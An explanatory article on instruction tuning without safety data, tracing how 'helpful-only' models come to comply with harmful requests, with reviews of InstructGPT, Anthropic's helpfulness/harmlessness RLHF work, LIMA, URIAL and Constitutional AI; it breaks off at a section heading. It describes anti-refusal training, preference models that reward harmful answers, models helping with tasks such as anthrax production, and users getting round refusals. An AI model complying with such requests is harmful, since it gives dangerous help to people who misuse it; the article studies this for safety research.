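# Instruction tuning without safety data and its effect on harmful compliance

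## Base models, instruction tuning and safety data

Instruction tuning without safety data is the practice of training a language model to carry out requests without showing it how to treat harmful ones. It often happens by default, because the public datasets for such training contain few examples of harmful requests. AI companies also do it on purpose when they want a version of a model that answers everything. A model trained on a large part of the web may have learned how to make a poison but still be bad at explaining it to anyone who asks. Instruction tuning makes the model good at explaining things, and this skill may extend to the poison if nothing in the training marks some requests as ones to refuse. How dangerous the resulting model is depends on how the developers trained it and which other model it is compared with. The usual label for such models, "helpful-only", doesn't specify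 either.

### From continuing text to answering requests

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. It learns how documents continue, and it treats a question as the start of a document. In a common example, given by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a plausible continuation because many web pages contain lists of questions.

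Real models do the same. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments instead of a story. When asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, however, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. So a base model is erratic, but it can answer questions. In another of Lambert's examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then moves on to gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

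Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good answers. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which means it raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the good answer, given the request and the answer so far. This is the loss function of pretraining with one change: developers normally leave the tokens of the request out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not to imitate users. They also wrap each request and answer in fixed markers that show whose turn it is, the "chat template". After enough examples, a marker that opens the assistant's turn is a strong cue that an answer comes next.

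*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) says that, intuitively, instruction tuning teaches a model to follow the prompt rather than extend it as a pattern, and teaches it which sorts of text are desirable responses. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the model only becomes more strongly inclined to complete a question with an answer. This is probably slightly oversimplified, but it is consistent with how little compute the tuning takes. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts to tune the largest GPT-3 on demonstrations, which took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for pretraining. The tuned model must have learned nearly all the chemistry it can state before instruction tuning.

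A preference model (many authors write "reward model") is a second model that scores answers. People look at two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer, and the preference model learns a score $r(x, y)$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Equal scores predict that people will split evenly between the two answers, and a two-point difference predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

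Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses these scores as the reward. The tuned model writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and the training shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, the tuned descendant of GPT-3, the quantity to maximise was essentially

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right],$$

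where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same model as instruction tuning left it. The second term is a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point, because a model that chases the score without restraint finds answers that score well and read badly. Lambert describes the division of labour this way: instruction tuning supplies the question-and-answer format, while RLHF works on whole responses and brings in information about what to avoid, which a set of good examples lacks. Developers now add further stages, chiefly reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

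These formulas contain no term for harm, so how a model responds to a request for a poison recipe depends on which requests and answers were in the training data, which answers human raters preferred, and how the training generalises to requests the data did not cover.

### Safety data, and how it came to be separate

Safety data are training examples or comparisons that show how to respond to harmful requests. They usually favour a refusal, which declines to give the help requested and sometimes includes a reason or a safer suggestion. In a set of demonstrations, a safety example has the same format as any other request and response. It might pair a question about how to make a dirty bomb with a one-sentence apology that declines to answer. In a set of comparisons, a safety example is a harmful request with two answers, the more harmful of which is marked as worse.

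Safety demonstrations can be easy to make. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 2,000 questions from a collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour from a chatbot. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, write safe responses, most of which were refusals, and checked the results by hand. They made their own dataset because they knew of no existing instruction-tuning dataset designed with safety in mind.

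The distinction between helpfulness and harmlessness goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness includes politely refusing to aid in a dangerous act such as building a bomb, and ideally recognising the same request in disguise. Under their definition of helpfulness, the assistant should attempt a task as long as doing so isn't harmful, so helping with the bomb would not count as helpful. They note that the two could be defined as a single criterion, but they kept them separate because active harm is easier in practice to tell apart from a withheld benefit. At this stage the separation was conceptual, apart from a small test set with about fifty hand-written comparisons for each criterion.

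A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate training data for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two responses at every turn. On the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest response. On the harmlessness task, they did red-teaming, trying to provoke harmful behaviour such as abusive language or help with planning a bank robbery. They picked the *more* harmful response, so the one they rejected was the one a harmless assistant should give. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the last round included no red-teaming. Bai and colleagues relied mostly on the workers' intuition for what counted as helpful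 or harmful, and the instruction to pick the more helpful response no longer included the proviso about harm.

Because the helpfulness and safety data are separate, anyone can train a model on just one of them. Bai and colleagues trained a "purely helpful" model on the helpfulness data alone, and crowdworkers found it far easier to red-team than the model trained on both.

OpenAI had made a less clear-cut choice with InstructGPT a month earlier. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but asked their labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The labellers who wrote and ranked the training answers were still supposed to keep toxic and biased language in mind, so InstructGPT is something like a helpful-only model trained with some safety data.

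### Three recipes for a "helpful-only" model

Developers use the name helpful-only for the products of at least three procedures.

The simplest form of instruction tuning without safety data is ordinary tuning on everyday tasks. Bianchi and colleagues trained their reference model this way, tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 20,000 general-purpose instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. No one removed refusals or rewarded compliance, and the data hardly touch on harmful requests. But "no safety data" often means only that nobody added any deliberately. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a large collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals. Vicuna, one such model, declines to explain how to kill someone. Alpaca also contains text generated by a closed commercial model, so in principle it could pass on refusals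 too.

A company with a finished product usually has a large training set with refusals throughout, and it filters them out. If the filter deletes only the refusals, every harmful request left in the data is one that was answered, so the filtered set demonstrates compliance. If the filter also deletes the harmful requests, the data has no examples of how to respond to them, much as in plain instruction tuning.

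Anti-refusal training goes further than filtering by teaching compliance directly, through demonstrations or rewards. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe a helpful-only version of GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. To make it, OpenAI first removed safety-relevant queries and refusals from the post-training data, and then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. Wang and colleagues also use a helpful-only version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which they describe only as "trained without safety data". This model still refuses in some domains, although users can often get round its refusals more easily than those of the standard o3-mini. Evidently, leaving out safety data does not always eliminate refusals.

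Results from plain instruction tuning and anti-refusal training do not automatically carry over to each other. Plain instruction tuning does not directly train the model on harmful requests, so how it handles them is generalised from harmless requests. If the model complies, that is evidence that learning to be helpful is enough to produce harmful compliance. Anti-refusal training can't supply this evidence because it rewards the model for answering everything. Conversely, refusals that survive plain instruction tuning may not survive a reward for compliance. Any side effects of anti-refusal training, such as changes in the model's general character, could come from practice in doing harmful things rather than from missing safety data.

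Bai and colleagues started all their RLHF from a model they had already trained to behave as though a set of helpful, honest and harmless sample dialogues preceded every conversation. Their purely helpful model therefore did not start as a raw base model. Although its preference data covered only helpfulness, it may have learned some harmless behavior before RLHF began.

### A weaker and a stronger claim

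The statement that instruction tuning without safety data makes models dangerous can mean two things. The weaker claim is that models tuned without safety data are more harmful than models tuned with it. The stronger claim is that they are also more harmful than their own base models. The weaker claim could be true and the stronger one false if the base models would already have given the harmful answers. In that case, safety data would remove a danger that came from pretraining, and instruction tuning on its own would add none.

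A fairly straightforward way to test the weaker claim is to train one base model several times on the same ordinary instructions, varying only the safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues did this, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to their 20,000 instructions, and compared the results with a model trained without any. They also argue that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to make it produce harmful content. That claim is much closer to the stronger one, and varying the safety examples can't establish it.

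Testing the stronger claim requires comparing the same model before and after tuning, and it is hard to make that comparison fair. If a base model responds to a harmful request with five more requests, it has done no harm, but it would be odd to call it safe. Askell and colleagues left completely unprompted models out of their human comparisons because these models were very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format or stop in the right place. Researchers can instead give the base model a few sample questions and answers before the real question. In the InstructGPT results on ordinary requests, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt 71% of the time. Part of the apparent difference between base and tuned models therefore comes from how people prompt them.

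Whether a base model or an instruction-tuned model is more harmful can also depend on the request. Ouyang and colleagues used an automatic classifier to compare the toxicity of InstructGPT and GPT-3. InstructGPT was less toxic when the models were told to be respectful, about equally toxic when they were given no such instruction, and much more toxic when they were explicitly told to be toxic. Offensive language is a mild harm compared with a recipe for a poison, and InstructGPT is an imperfect example of a helpful-only model, but the study does directly compare a base model with an instruction-tuned one.

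Whether to compare a tuned model with the bare base model or a well-prompted one depends on whose misuse is at issue. For a casual user who types a question and reads the output, the bare base model is the fair comparison, and tuning could make a large difference. Someone with the skill and patience to write a good prompt may already get most of what the base model can produce, so it is much harder to argue that tuning makes a large difference for that person.

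## How instruction tuning turns knowledge into direct answers

Tuning a model on recipes, essays and arithmetic problems can make it more likely to explain how to make a poison, even if the training set never mentions one. This happens because the training objective doesn't constrain how the model responds to requests outside the training set, and because the model's habit of answering generalises far beyond the requests it was trained on.

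### What the loss leaves open

The instruction-tuning loss, $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ summed over the training set $D$, has no term for harm. It falls when a demonstrated answer becomes more likely, whether that answer is an apology or instructions for a bomb. The loss doesn't depend on how the model would reply to requests that aren't in $D$.

The gap is easier to see in an equivalent form of the objective, which Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use to compare training methods. Up to a constant, minimising the loss means minimising

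$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p_{\text{demo}}(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers lies from the demonstrated one. The average covers only the requests in the training set, so any other request has a weight of zero. One model could refuse every question about bombs and another could answer them all, and if they agreed about omelettes and everything else in the training set, they would have exactly the same loss.

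Which of these two models the training produces depends on side effects. A training step of size $\eta$ on one pair $(x, y)$ moves the parameters in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-probability of a different answer $y'$ to a different request $x'$ by

$$\eta\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

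This product is large and positive when both answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. An omelette recipe and a poison recipe both follow the marker that opens the assistant's turn, address the question directly, and list ingredients before steps. Training on omelette recipes should therefore make the poison recipe more likely too, unless the model produces harmful and harmless answers through separate internal mechanisms. When the training set includes safety data, refusals generalize to unseen requests in the same way.

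### Three conditions for a usable harmful answer

For a harmful request to yield real help, the model must treat the text as a request, it must not refuse, and its answer must be correct and usable. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{request}) \times P(\text{no refusal} \mid \text{request}) \times P(\text{usable} \mid \text{request, no refusal}).$$

In the table below, "recognition", "non-refusal" and "usability" stand for these factors. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how the product behaves.

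| Model (invented numbers) | Recognition | Non-refusal | Usability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Tuned without safety data | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Tuned with safety data | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Tuned without safety data, from a base model with a strong habit of refusing | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Tuning without safety data raises the product almost sixfold, although no single factor more than doubles. An evaluation that counted only refusals would show the change from 0.5 to 0.9 but miss most of the increase.

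The model tuned with safety data is less harmful than the base model only because it refuses. Its usability is as high as that of the model tuned without safety data. A user who got around every refusal would raise its product to 0.98 × 0.4, or about 0.39.

In the last row, the habit of refusing comes from the base model, since the tuning data contained no refusals. Some base models refuse harmful requests even after tuning on mathematics alone. Whether tuning has made this model more dangerous depends on how often its own base version refused. Suppose the base version had the same recognition and usability as the base model in the first row. If its non-refusal was 0.2, its product was 0.024, and tuning raised that fivefold to 0.12. If its non-refusal was 0.5, tuning made refusals more common by lowering non-refusal to 0.3, but the product still doubled from 0.06 to 0.12. With these numbers,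 tuning reduces harm relative to the first row only if non-refusal falls below about 0.15.

### Where the factors depend on each other

The formula is exact for a single request as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it. It goes wrong when someone averages each factor over many requests and then multiplies the averages. In another invented case, half the requests are petty and half are grave, and the model recognises all of them as requests. For petty requests, non-refusal is 0.9 and usability is 0.6. For grave requests, both are 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.35, which multiply to 0.175, but the true average harm is (0.54 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.275. The product of averages is too low because the model refuses most often where its answers would have been least usable. Neither figure shows that nearly all the usable answers concern petty requests.

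A model can refuse a request only if it treats the text as something to respond to. A base model that continues a question with more questions isn't doing that, so it isn't refusing. Tuning that helps the model recognize requests may therefore reveal a tendency to refuse that these continuations had hidden.

Non-refusal also depends on how a request is worded. A model may reject a hateful opinion when a user asks whether it agrees, but still write in support of that opinion when told to. An answer with vague steps and a long warning is less usable but doesn't count as a refusal, so two evaluators could reasonably assign it to different factors.

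### Why a small amount of tuning reaches so far

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that a little tuning is enough. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when answering users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The team tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and wrote or edited the other 250.

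Human raters then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model tuned from the same base on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. It failed on only four of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set. It could also hold a coherent conversation over several turns, though its 1,000 training examples included no dialogues.

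LIMA's training data included 13 toxic or malicious prompts paired with full or partial refusals, so it is not a pure case of tuning without safety data. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit. The 13 examples evidently taught it something about refusing, but less about recognising when to refuse.

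Preference votes depend on style as well as substance, so they can't show directly where the substance came from. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared models token by token instead. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base version ranked each token the chat version chose, given the same preceding text. The base version ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly reflected style and caution, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base version would also have picked the tokens for the breed's name and weight.

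This comparison understates the effect of tuning, because the base model always continued the chat model's text and never had to begin an answer itself. The two models differed most in the first few tokens. For a harmful request, those tokens may almost entirely determine whether the model complies. "I cannot" and "Here are" differ by only a token or two, and after "Here are" the base model might complete the answer without any more of the chat model's text.

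Lin and colleagues also tried to get the effect of tuning without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, places a prompt of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question, containing a general description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version.

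The safety scores in the same experiment came from 200 malicious or red-teaming prompts. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with a bare template that marked where the answer should begin, 1.97 with a few ordinary sample answers, and 4.29 with URIAL. But URIAL's prompt contains safety data, because its description of the assistant mentions refusing and one of its sample exchanges steers a user away from torturing a friend. The two low scores show that a base model can give many unsafe answers without any tuning if the prompt makes clear that an answer comes next.

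*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, by Hewitt and colleagues, shows most clearly how little the tuning data need to teach. In "response tuning", they trained Llama 2 7B on only the answers from LIMA's dataset, without the requests. An automatic judge still preferred its responses to those of a normally tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time against the same normally tuned model.

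The model must have learned to match answers to requests during pretraining. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model, given a request, assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to some other request. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so for 80.4% of pairs and the tuned version for 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to requests, but it gave every proper answer a lower probability than some other continuation. Raising the probability of answers in general was enough to make the model produce answers that matched the requests.

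Training on answers to general requests also turned out to be unnecessary. After training on 1,000 school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests, and after training on 571 poems it won 22.9%. A model trained only to write poems from titles would still write a recipe or a biography on request. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which replied to almost everything with chess moves. The same pattern held for OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally put any instruction data into pretraining, so it probably doesn't depend on hidden instruction tuning during pretraining.

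Three hand-written rules brought the win rate of Llama 2 7B to 24.4% without any training. The first made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, the second penalised repeated tokens, and the third shifted the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The third rule lowered the probabilities of words including "I", "We" and "Should" because base models often began mistaken refusals with them. None of the rules depends on what the user asked.

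This may explain why tuning also affects responses to harmful requests. If tuning mostly makes a model less likely to give non-answers in general, the change applies to questions about poison as much as to questions about cooking. It raises recognition for both, and may suppress any refusals the base model gave to either. This is an extrapolation, since Hewitt and colleagues did not test harmful requests. They advise developers who tune a model for one narrow task to run the same safety tests as for a general chatbot.

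### What tuning adds besides format

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis object that "format" and "knowledge" are too vague to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both with a quantity that researchers can estimate. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

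$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\ \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. A short program means that the model already holds most of what the task requires.

The programs can be very short. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of text, raised Olmo 3 32B, one of these models, to 72.2%. Straight after pretraining, the smaller Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After its developers' full post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score.

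By this measure, post-training mostly reduces how much information someone must supply to use an ability. This matters most to casual users, who supply a single question. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the developers' post-training data included the training sets of two of the benchmarks. None of the tasks was harmful, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to judge how much easier releasing a model's weights makes an unsafe task.

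Their results also show that post-training does more than make existing knowledge easier to access. It raised the best mathematics score for another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so the later stages had added something that the longest programs could not get out of the pretrained model. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, had already found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step question answering keeps rising with the number of post-training examples, following a power law. They also found that suitable post-training makes a model much better at learning and using new knowledge, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis is only that a good score should be easy to reach, not the highest attainable one. If so, both sides can be right, and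 they disagree mostly over how high to set $\delta$.

Learning to refuse seems to require much shallower changes to a model than improving at mathematics. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of Llama 2's base version except the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. They trained that layer to imitate the chat version. This eliminated harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful questions, just as full safety training had, but it recovered on average only 58% of the chat version's improvement in mathematics. In one example, the modified model set out a sum step by step in the chat version's style but added it up wrongly. In terms of the three factors, shallow changes can shift non-refusal almost completely, but usability on tasks that need reasoning requires deeper ones.

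The same study's results can be roughly compared with the invented table. Without any tuning, Llama 2 7B had a harm rate of 0.66 on AdvBench, compared with only 0.3 from multiplying the table's recognition and non-refusal values for a base model. Tuning on LIMA's examples raised the rate to 0.84. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the rate rose only from 0.80 to 0.82. The table's figures for a model tuned without safety data look more realistic. Of the first 50 responses to malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues read from such a model, 44 (88%) were unsafe, which happens to match the table's 0.98 × 0.9.

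So the sixfold increase in the table probably overstates the effect of tuning on models like these, at least when the base model gets a prompt that invites an answer. The few refusals in LIMA may have lowered the tuned models' harm rates, and a harm rate doesn't measure whether the instructions would work. The average harm score of the 13-billion-parameter model did rise, from 4.34 to 4.61, on a scale where the chat version scores 1.00. If a base model already answers four out of five harmful questions, tuning can't make it much more dangerous unless it improves the answers.

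Models often hold information that their answers don't use, so their answers can improve without the models learning new facts. Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread*, using true and false statements containing a negation. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions, and the probes told true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly when asked, and post-training fixed their answers.

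In another task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Their internal states also carried this information, but post-training made their answers worse on average. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the tuning data then improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but inverted them on chat messages. Tuning thus changes how a model turns what it represents into an answer, and it could make a harmful answer that depends on this kind of knowledge better or worse.

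Tuning can also damage a model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues cite a case where instruction tuning on one public dataset cut a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on a broad knowledge test from 42.5 to 30.3. They also found that Mistral's official instruction-tuned version said Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL gave the correct new name. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews research showing that trying to add new facts during instruction tuning tends to disrupt the model's internal consistency and make it invent things more often.

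### How far the word "amplifier" fits

Instruction tuning is like an amplifier in one respect, which is that it depends on what is already there. Here that is the model's latent knowledge, meaning what it learned in pretraining and could state, whether or not it does so when asked. Usability is the chance that the model learned a correct procedure multiplied by the chance that it presents the procedure usably. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model learned a correct procedure for half of the harmful requests it receives, and that tuning raises the chance of a usable presentation from 0.4 to 0.8. Usability then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, as in the table, and no amount of further tuning can raise it above 0.5. For the other half of the requests, the tuned model gives fluent, well-organised but wrong instructions, which an evaluator without the relevant expertise could easily score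 as harmful.

Instruction tuning differs from a real amplifier, which applies roughly the same gain to every signal. Recognition and non-refusal are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1. A base model that already scores 0.9 on both has little room to increase, far less than one that rarely answers at all. The gain can also be less than one when tuning brings out refusals or erases knowledge.

In reinforcement learning the gain depends steeply on the reward. Li and Liu show that, at the optimum of the usual objective with its penalty for drifting from the starting model $p_0$, the relative odds of two responses to the same request satisfy

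$$\log \frac{q(y_a \mid x)}{q(y_b \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_0(y_a \mid x)}{p_0(y_b \mid x)} + \frac{R(x, y_a) - R(x, y_b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose a refusal starts out 1,000 times as likely as a harmful answer. The answer becomes more likely than the refusal once its reward advantage exceeds $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. With an illustrative $\beta = 0.1$, that is 0.69 points. If the reward comes from a preference model, raters need to favour the answer only two to one to produce that gap. Practical training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows how a modest preference for helpfulness could overcome a strong tendency to refuse.

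The formula works by reweighting, so it can only promote responses that the starting model gives some probability. In principle this excludes nothing, because a language model gives every string of tokens at least a tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore consider only the responses a model can produce within a finite budget of attempts and computing power, which they call its "accessible support". Training that makes a response in this set more frequent counts as elicitation, even if the model originally produced it only once in many tries. A response that depends on a long chain of individually unlikely steps may fall outside the set, and training that brings it inside counts as creating a capability. Li and Liu's position paper gives no procedure for measuring where the boundary lies.

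On this account, instruction tuning on everyday requests should make a model more reliably explain hazards that it could already describe some of the time, but should do little for a synthesis route that it never learned. This limit applies only to that sort of data. Li and Liu point out that training with the same supervised loss can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, if the demonstrations come from a stronger model, a search procedure or tool use. A helpful-only model tuned on a lot of advanced chemistry might well exceed what its base version could do, even if every harmful request were filtered out of the data. Training in general reasoning could have a similar effect if it lets a model work out a procedure by combining facts it previously knew only separately. Both possibilities are inferences from results on harmless tasks.

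Developers who want to limit the harmful knowledge that instruction tuning can draw on have to work on pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed documents related to biological threats before training. They used a list of terms such as "pathogen" to flag documents, then a small classifier to choose which of those to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes this kind of filtering as highly effective, whereas removing a capability that a base model already has is extremely hard.

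Even after developers filter the training data, the limits of a model's knowledge are hard to find. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and early language models sometimes knew things that did not seem to be in their training data. A developer who tunes a model trained on filtered data, without adding safety data, still has to test what it can explain.

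## Experiments that compare helpful-only models with their base models

Most experiments with helpful-only models compare them with models trained on safety data, which tests only the weaker claim. Testing the stronger claim, that helpfulness training makes a model more harmful than its own base version, requires measurements from before and after the training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) came close to making this comparison, although they mainly aimed to train harmless models using a language model's feedback in place of human labels for harm.

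### A training run that starts from the base model

Bai and colleagues trained a helpful-only model with RLHF, using human comparisons that covered only helpfulness. They started RLHF directly from a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters, whereas in their April 2022 paper they had started from a model that already imitated harmless sample dialogues. The first snapshot of the run is therefore the base model, and the later snapshots show how helpfulness training changed it.

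To measure harmfulness, they chose 64 red-team prompts by hand from those they had kept out of training, and sampled 256 responses to each. A second language model scored the resulting conversations from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most harmful. This scorer had learned from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and then rated their own success. For a conversation $c$ with a human rating $h$, its training minimised

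$$\big(s(c) - h\big)^2,$$

so the score $s(c)$ predicts how successful the attacker would have felt.

By this measure, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training. A second model, trained with RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, became progressively less harmful. Both runs started from pretrained models and used the same prompts and training settings, so the difference between them almost certainly comes from the preference data.

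Bai and colleagues warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated, because workers have their own standards for what deserves a 2 or a 4. Poor calibration would affect the level of the scores more than the trend, since the same scorer rated every snapshot.

The scorer's training data probably included no answers from a helpful-only model. The human ratings came from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which tested four types of model, none of them helpful-only. The scorer could therefore have rated the answers of a fluent and willing assistant too high or too low.

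Part of the increase may also come from the model learning to answer questions at all. If a base model responds to a question about burglary with a string of unrelated questions, the scorer should give it a low rating. The increase might be much smaller compared with a well-prompted base model.

### How the training rewarded harmful answers

The set-up makes it hard to say why the helpful-only model became more harmful. Bai and colleagues used the same prompts for all their reinforcement learning runs to keep the comparison controlled. About 610,000 of these prompts were for helpfulness and 674,000 were for red-teaming, so more than half of the prompts used to train the helpful-only model in these runs were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. A language model had written most of them.

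These prompts came without answers for the model to learn from. But each response received a reward from a preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

The April 2022 paper shows how such a preference model is likely to treat harmful requests. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. The models trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful of two responses to red-team prompts, probably because the more harmful response was more often the one that did what the user asked.

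Reinforcement learning on red-team prompts with this kind of reward is closer to anti-refusal training than to plain instruction tuning, even though nobody had to label a harmful answer as the better one. The preference model's scoring of helpfulness generalized from ordinary requests to harmful ones, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce the answers that scored highly.

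The experiment therefore supports the claim that training on helpfulness preferences is enough to produce harmful compliance. It is weaker evidence about plain instruction tuning, which does not reward the model for complying with harmful requests. A fairer test of instruction tuning would repeat the run without the red-team prompts.

### Why the crowdworkers' ratings are harder to read

Bai and colleagues also collected human comparisons of their models. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose between their responses at every turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If one model's score is $\Delta$ points higher than another's, workers should prefer its responses with probability

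$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. As with preference-model scores, only the differences have a meaning.

The helpful-only model's harmlessness score fell later in training. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because the model became more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax. That explanation would agree with the automatic scores. However, the harmlessness score also fell for the model trained on both kinds of data, even though the automatic scorer rated that model less and less harmful.

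They attribute the second decline to the model becoming more evasive. They had told the workers to prefer a thoughtful explanation to a flat refusal when both were equally harmless, so a model that answered every red-team prompt with "I can't answer that" could lose comparisons without doing any harm. Since these Elo scores depend on how a model refuses as well as on how much harm it does, a falling score doesn't by itself show that a model has become more dangerous.

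A decline over the later stages also doesn't show that the helpful-only model ended up below its base model, because its score could have risen earlier. A base model sometimes produces abuse that nobody asked for, and helpfulness training might suppress this before it makes the model much more willing to help with crimes. If most of the 64 fixed prompts asked for harmful assistance, the automatic score could rise throughout the same period, and both measures would be accurate because they cover different kinds of harm.

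The two methods also give the models different requests. With fixed prompts, every snapshot gets the same 64 situations. In a live conversation, the crowdworker reads each response before choosing the next request, so a cooperative model may receive increasingly harmful ones. The live test is therefore more realistic, but it is harder to tell how much of a difference in results comes from the model rather than the conversation.

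### Comparisons with safety-trained and prompted models

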